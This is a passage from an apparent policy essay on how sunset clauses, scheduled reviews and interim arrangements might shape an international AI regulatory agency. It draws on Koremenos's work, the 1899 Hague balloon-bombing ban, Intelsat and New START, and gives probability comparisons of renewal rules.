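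Something similar could happen with particular AI dangers. If a treaty restricted models that help people make biological weapons, developers would have a reason to find ways to remove that ability while keeping the rest of the model useful. Members could then use an annex to tighten the required safeguards as the methods improved. Developers could not respond the same way to a limit on general capability, because the ability that worries governments is also what the companies are selling. Members who tried to tighten such a limit by majority vote could expect resistance closer to what the IMO met over its charge on ships.

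## What sunset clauses do to an agency and its members

An adaptive mandate lets members correct an agency's rules, but only if enough of them agree. If they don't, the agency normally carries on under its old rules. A sunset clause instead ends the agency, or one of its powers, on a set date unless members renew it. This protects against lock-in because nobody has to win a vote to remove an outdated rule. But members can also lose a useful agency because of a quarrel, a missed deadline or one government's refusal to renew it.

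### Four forms

The strictest sunset clauses end the whole agreement, along with any agency it created. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired this way in February 2026.

Drafters can instead put an end date on a single power, as MIRI's draft treaty does with its thirty-day emergency changes. Similarly, the panel of experts that monitored UN sanctions on North Korea had a mandate that the Security Council had to renew every year. Russia vetoed the renewal in March 2024 and the panel closed a month later, but the sanctions had no end date and stayed in force.

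A scheduled review is milder than a true sunset clause. Members meet on a set date to decide whether to change or close the agency, but it continues if they decide nothing. The General Assembly's coming review of the UN's two AI bodies is close to this form.

States can also set up a temporary body, set a timetable for negotiating a permanent one, and keep the temporary body running until the permanent one takes over. The founders of Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, chose this arrangement in 1964.

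### Fixed terms as a way to learn

Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist, explains in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) why states might want an agreement to end. States often don't know when they sign how the agreement will divide the gains between them, and they can find out only by trying it. A short first agreement lets them see the results and then negotiate a fairer division, perhaps a permanent one.

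Suppose two states found an agency that produces benefits worth 20 a year. Each expects to get 10, but one may get 16 and the other 4. Under a ten-year agreement, the lucky state would then get 160 in total and the unlucky one 40. If they signed for five years and then renegotiated an equal split, the totals would be 130 and 70. Each state's average is 100 either way, less the cost of negotiating twice, but a cautious government will often accept that cost to avoid the risk of getting only 40. The unlucky state also has less reason to break an agreement that it can soon renegotiate.

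In Koremenos's model, fixed terms become more attractive as states grow less certain how an agreement's gains will be divided, and less attractive when there is more "noise", meaning other events that members could mistake for effects of the agreement. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) also predicts that states will use fixed terms more when they are more averse to risk and less when such terms are burdensome. Koremenos tested these predictions on a random sample of agreements about economics, the environment, human rights and security, and found strong support for them.

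An AI agency would probably face high uncertainty and high noise. After five years, members would know who had paid for the inspections and whose companies had lost sales, but they would find it much harder to tell whether the agency had prevented a catastrophe. A fixed term would therefore do more to help them share the costs than to help them judge whether the agency worked.

The model also assumes that the states start with the same beliefs and that their bargaining power stays the same until they renegotiate. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI. Rivals might accept fair rules while neither knows who will win, but a country that has pulled ahead five years later could let the agreement lapse and negotiate new terms from a stronger position.

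Koremenos's main case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to be permanent, but West Germany, Italy and other countries did not want to give up nuclear weapons forever under an untested treaty. The negotiators settled on an initial term of 25 years from 1970, after which a majority of members would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The text did not list ending the treaty as an option, so the clause was weaker than New START's.

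Members reviewed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty every five years and learned that some of their fears had been wrong. Koremenos found, for example, that the treaty had not prevented European integration. In May 1995, members extended it indefinitely without a vote. The case fits Koremenos's theory well, but she used it to illustrate the theory, so it is not an independent test. The treaty's initial 25-year term would be a very long trial for an AI agency, whose original rules might be out of date within two or three years.

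### A ban that lapsed as aircraft arrived

A much shorter trial had a worse result. At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, Russia proposed a permanent ban on dropping explosives from balloons. Balloons were almost useless for bombing at the time. When the Austrians tried to bomb Venice with balloons in 1849, the wind blew the balloons back over the Austrian lines, according to most of the accounts cited in *Aerial Bombardment* (Royse, 1928).

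William Crozier, an American delegate, objected that nobody had any experience with the weapons they proposed "to prohibit forever", and suggested a five-year ban instead. The Russian delegate asked for at least ten years but gave way. Crozier's objection was an early version of the case against premature rules, though he may have been protecting American interests. The US government was paying the inventor Samuel Langley $50,000 to build an aeroplane that could carry a person, and Royse thinks such experiments probably influenced Crozier's request.

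The same conference rejected Russian proposals to freeze the size of armies for five years and naval budgets for three. Governments would not accept even temporary limits on forces they relied on. A short term may therefore win over a state that is unsure how much a rule will hurt its interests, but not one that already expects serious harm. The leading AI companies, and the governments that count on them, may already expect such harm.

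The 1899 Hague ban on dropping projectiles from balloons began on 4 September 1900 and expired five years later, by which time the Wright brothers had flown. When the next Hague conference renewed it in 1907, many governments had become more cautious about giving up air attack, according to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*. Britain and the United States ratified the renewal, but France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not. In 1911 an Italian pilot dropped bombs from an aeroplane in Libya.

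The new ban had a different flaw, because the *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (UK Treaty Series, 1910) set it to last until the close of a third peace conference, which never met. The ban is therefore still formally in force, though it has had little effect. It also stopped binding its members in any war that a non-member joined, so it did not restrain bombing in the First World War.

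A permanent ban would probably not have saved the cities that aircraft later bombed. The 1899 text, which the International Committee of the Red Cross reproduces as *Declaration (IV,1)*, let any state leave with a year's notice, even during the original five years. But under a permanent ban a state would have had to leave openly, while after 1905 a government that wanted bombers only had to decline to sign again.

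### Temporary rules that stayed until their replacement

When governments founded Intelsat in August 1964, nobody had yet run a commercial satellite network. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) sets out what members hoped to do: put a first satellite in place in 1965 and cover most of the world by late 1967, using satellites "of types to be determined". The agreement needed only two governments to take effect, and did so on the day it opened for signature.

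The United States had a dominant role under the interim rules. An American company, Comsat, managed the system and started with about 61% of the votes on the governing committee, where votes depended on investment. Other governments could accept this more easily because the arrangement was temporary. The committee had to recommend permanent terms by January 1969, and the United States then had to call a conference within three months. Members would aim to have the permanent agreement in force by January 1970.

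They missed that date by three years. The conference opened on time in February 1969, but the new agreement was not ready for signature until August 1971. It took effect on 12 February 1973, according to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981). Service continued during the delay because the interim rules remained in force until the permanent ones replaced them.

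Under the permanent agreement, an assembly represented all member states, and no single member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the board. The United States could have blocked these changes, which needed the support of members holding two thirds of the investment shares. Comsat, which held the US share, had 61%. New members could dilute that only to about 51%, so the other members could never reach two thirds without Comsat.

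Intelsat is an encouraging precedent for founding an AI agency before its final design is clear. But its members all wanted the service, and the United States needed foreign partners to receive its calls. If the interim rules for AI were weak and stayed in force until a replacement took effect, a country that benefited from them might never agree to anything stronger, and the rules could remain indefinitely.

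### A nuclear treaty that ran out

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, took effect in February 2011 for ten years, and the two countries could extend it once, for up to five more. Both had made the required arms cuts by February 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020). But they agreed on the extension only two days before the treaty would have expired in 2021.

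Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, which ended inspections and data exchanges. Both governments still indicated that they were keeping to the weapons limits, and there was no evidence of large-scale breaches, according to Chatham House's *The US and Russia’s nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026). In September 2025, Russia offered to respect the limits for another year. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an official American reply, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026).

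Trump had promised "a better agreement" and wanted it to include China, according to *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem* (Averre, 2026). Ten months later, there were still no negotiations on one. The American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Arms Control Association, 2026).

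Bad relations contributed to New START's end along with the end date, and treaties without end dates can also collapse. The United States left the permanent treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, for example. But leaving that treaty took a public decision and six months' notice, whereas New START ended because nobody acted.

Replacing an expired agreement may also get harder with time. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* warns that funding cuts at three parts of the US government have reduced the government's ability to carry out a new agreement, even if politics allowed one. An AI agency might lose its staff before its end date, because engineers who expected it to close could easily find work at the companies they inspected.

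### How a good agency can fail to win renewal

Suppose an AI agency with five member states works well, but its treaty ends after five years unless all of them renew it. If each state independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all five agree is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The chance that the agency survives three renewals in a row is only about 21%, even though each government is very likely to support it each time.

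Now suppose the agency continues unless a majority votes to end it. Three of the five members would have to vote against it, and each has a 10% chance of wanting to end it. The agency survives a single vote 99% of the time and all three votes 97% of the time.

A fair comparison must also include bad agencies. Suppose each government has a 30% chance of wanting to keep a bad one, perhaps because its companies or officials benefit.

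| Rule | Good agency survives one vote | Bad agency survives one vote |
|---|---|---|
| Ends unless all five renew it | 59% | 0.2% |
| Ends unless three of five renew it | 99% | 16% |
| Continues unless three of five end it | 99% | 16% |
| Continues unless all five end it | Almost always | 83% |

Unanimous renewal is very effective at removing bad agencies, but it also removes many good ones. When an agency is equally likely to be good or bad, unanimous renewal is better than majority renewal only if a bad agency does at least two and a half times as much harm as a good one does good. Someone who fears a mistaken military strike might believe the harm would be that large, but this seems unlikely for an agency that mostly registers models and inspects laboratories.

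The two majority rules give the same results because every state votes, but the default matters when members fail to decide. If there is a 10% chance that the meeting collapses before a vote, a good agency survives 89% of the time when the default is to end and 99% when it is to continue. A bad agency survives 15% and 25% of the time, respectively. The risk is real. In 2025, IMO members suspended their meeting on shipping emissions before voting on the new rules.

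Governments also influence one another, so their decisions are not independent. If all five always made the same choice, the good agency would survive 90% of the time under any of these rules. But if renewal must be unanimous, one determined opponent can block it. Thirteen of the Security Council's 15 members voted to keep the panel on North Korea in 2024, but Russia's veto ended it. Eleven countries set up their own monitoring team later that year, without a UN mandate.

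### Bad timing, bargaining and delay

Nobody choosing an end date in 2026 can know what AI will be like in 2031. The agency might expire in the middle of a crisis, or just after a new method makes dangerous models cheap to train. The timing is not entirely a matter of luck, because a limit on AI may be hardest to renew once it begins to restrain somebody. States willingly banned bombing from balloons when they gave up nothing by doing so, and lost interest in the ban as aircraft became useful.

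A grace period would help. Inspectors could keep their access for a year after a failed renewal, or the old rules could continue until new ones took effect, as they did at Intelsat. An end date tied to an event instead of the calendar may never arrive, because the event may not happen, as with the Hague conference that never met.

A renewal also gives members a chance to demand concessions. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty came up for extension in 1995, members without nuclear weapons obtained a commitment to finish negotiating a nuclear test ban by 1996 and a resolution supporting a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The test-ban treaty has not taken effect, and the Middle Eastern zone does not exist. Once the Non-Proliferation Treaty was permanent, these countries could no longer threaten to withhold an extension.

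Such bargaining is partly desirable under Koremenos's theory, since it lets members who did badly under the first agreement improve their share. It becomes dangerous when one member's refusal can end the agency. Under unanimous renewal, each of the five states could demand a higher compute threshold for its own companies in exchange for its vote. Majority rule weakens any single threat, though the United States and China would still have great influence because the agency could do little without them.

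Developers might also wait for the agency to expire instead of meeting its standards. This argument is untested, because no AI agency has yet had an end date. Suppose a company must spend $1 billion to meet a safety standard before it can release a model, and each year of delay costs it $300 million in lost profit. If the rule has ten years left, waiting would cost $3 billion, so the company does the safety work. If the rule has two years left, waiting would cost only $600 million, so the company has a reason to wait. Even a ten-year rule gives it that reason once less than about three years and four months remain.

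A company has less reason to wait for a rule to expire if it expects members to renew it. Members could therefore vote on renewal several years before the end date, though they would be relying on older evidence. During a temporary ban on large training runs, developers could also keep buying chips, then start much larger runs when the ban ended. Short terms do less harm to reporting duties, since a company gains little by delaying a report.

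### Matching the clause to the fear

| Main fear | Most suitable form | Possible use in an AI agency |
|---|---|---|
| A particular ban or threshold will prove mistaken | One power ends | A ban on some training runs lapses after two years unless a majority renews it |
| The agency will outlive its purpose or serve a few companies | Review, with continuation as the default | Members can close the agency by majority vote every five years |
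| The first bargain will prove unfair, or the design is unfinished | Interim arrangements | The first voting rules last until members approve permanent ones |
| A bad agency would do far more harm than a good one would prevent | The whole agency ends | All its powers expire unless every member renews them |

People who mainly fear a catastrophe should be wary of the last form, and of an end date on the ban they consider most important. Finke's fixed pause is closer to an interim arrangement than to a simple expiry, because a successor organisation would be ready when the pause ended.

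A treaty can apply different sunset clauses to different provisions, letting bans expire while registration and inspection continue by default. If a ban then lapsed because members could not agree, inspectors would still be in the laboratories and could see what developers did next. Members could use the inspectors' evidence to decide whether to renew a ban or bring back one that had lapsed. If inspection ended with the ban, members would have to decide with little more than what the companies chose to tell them.
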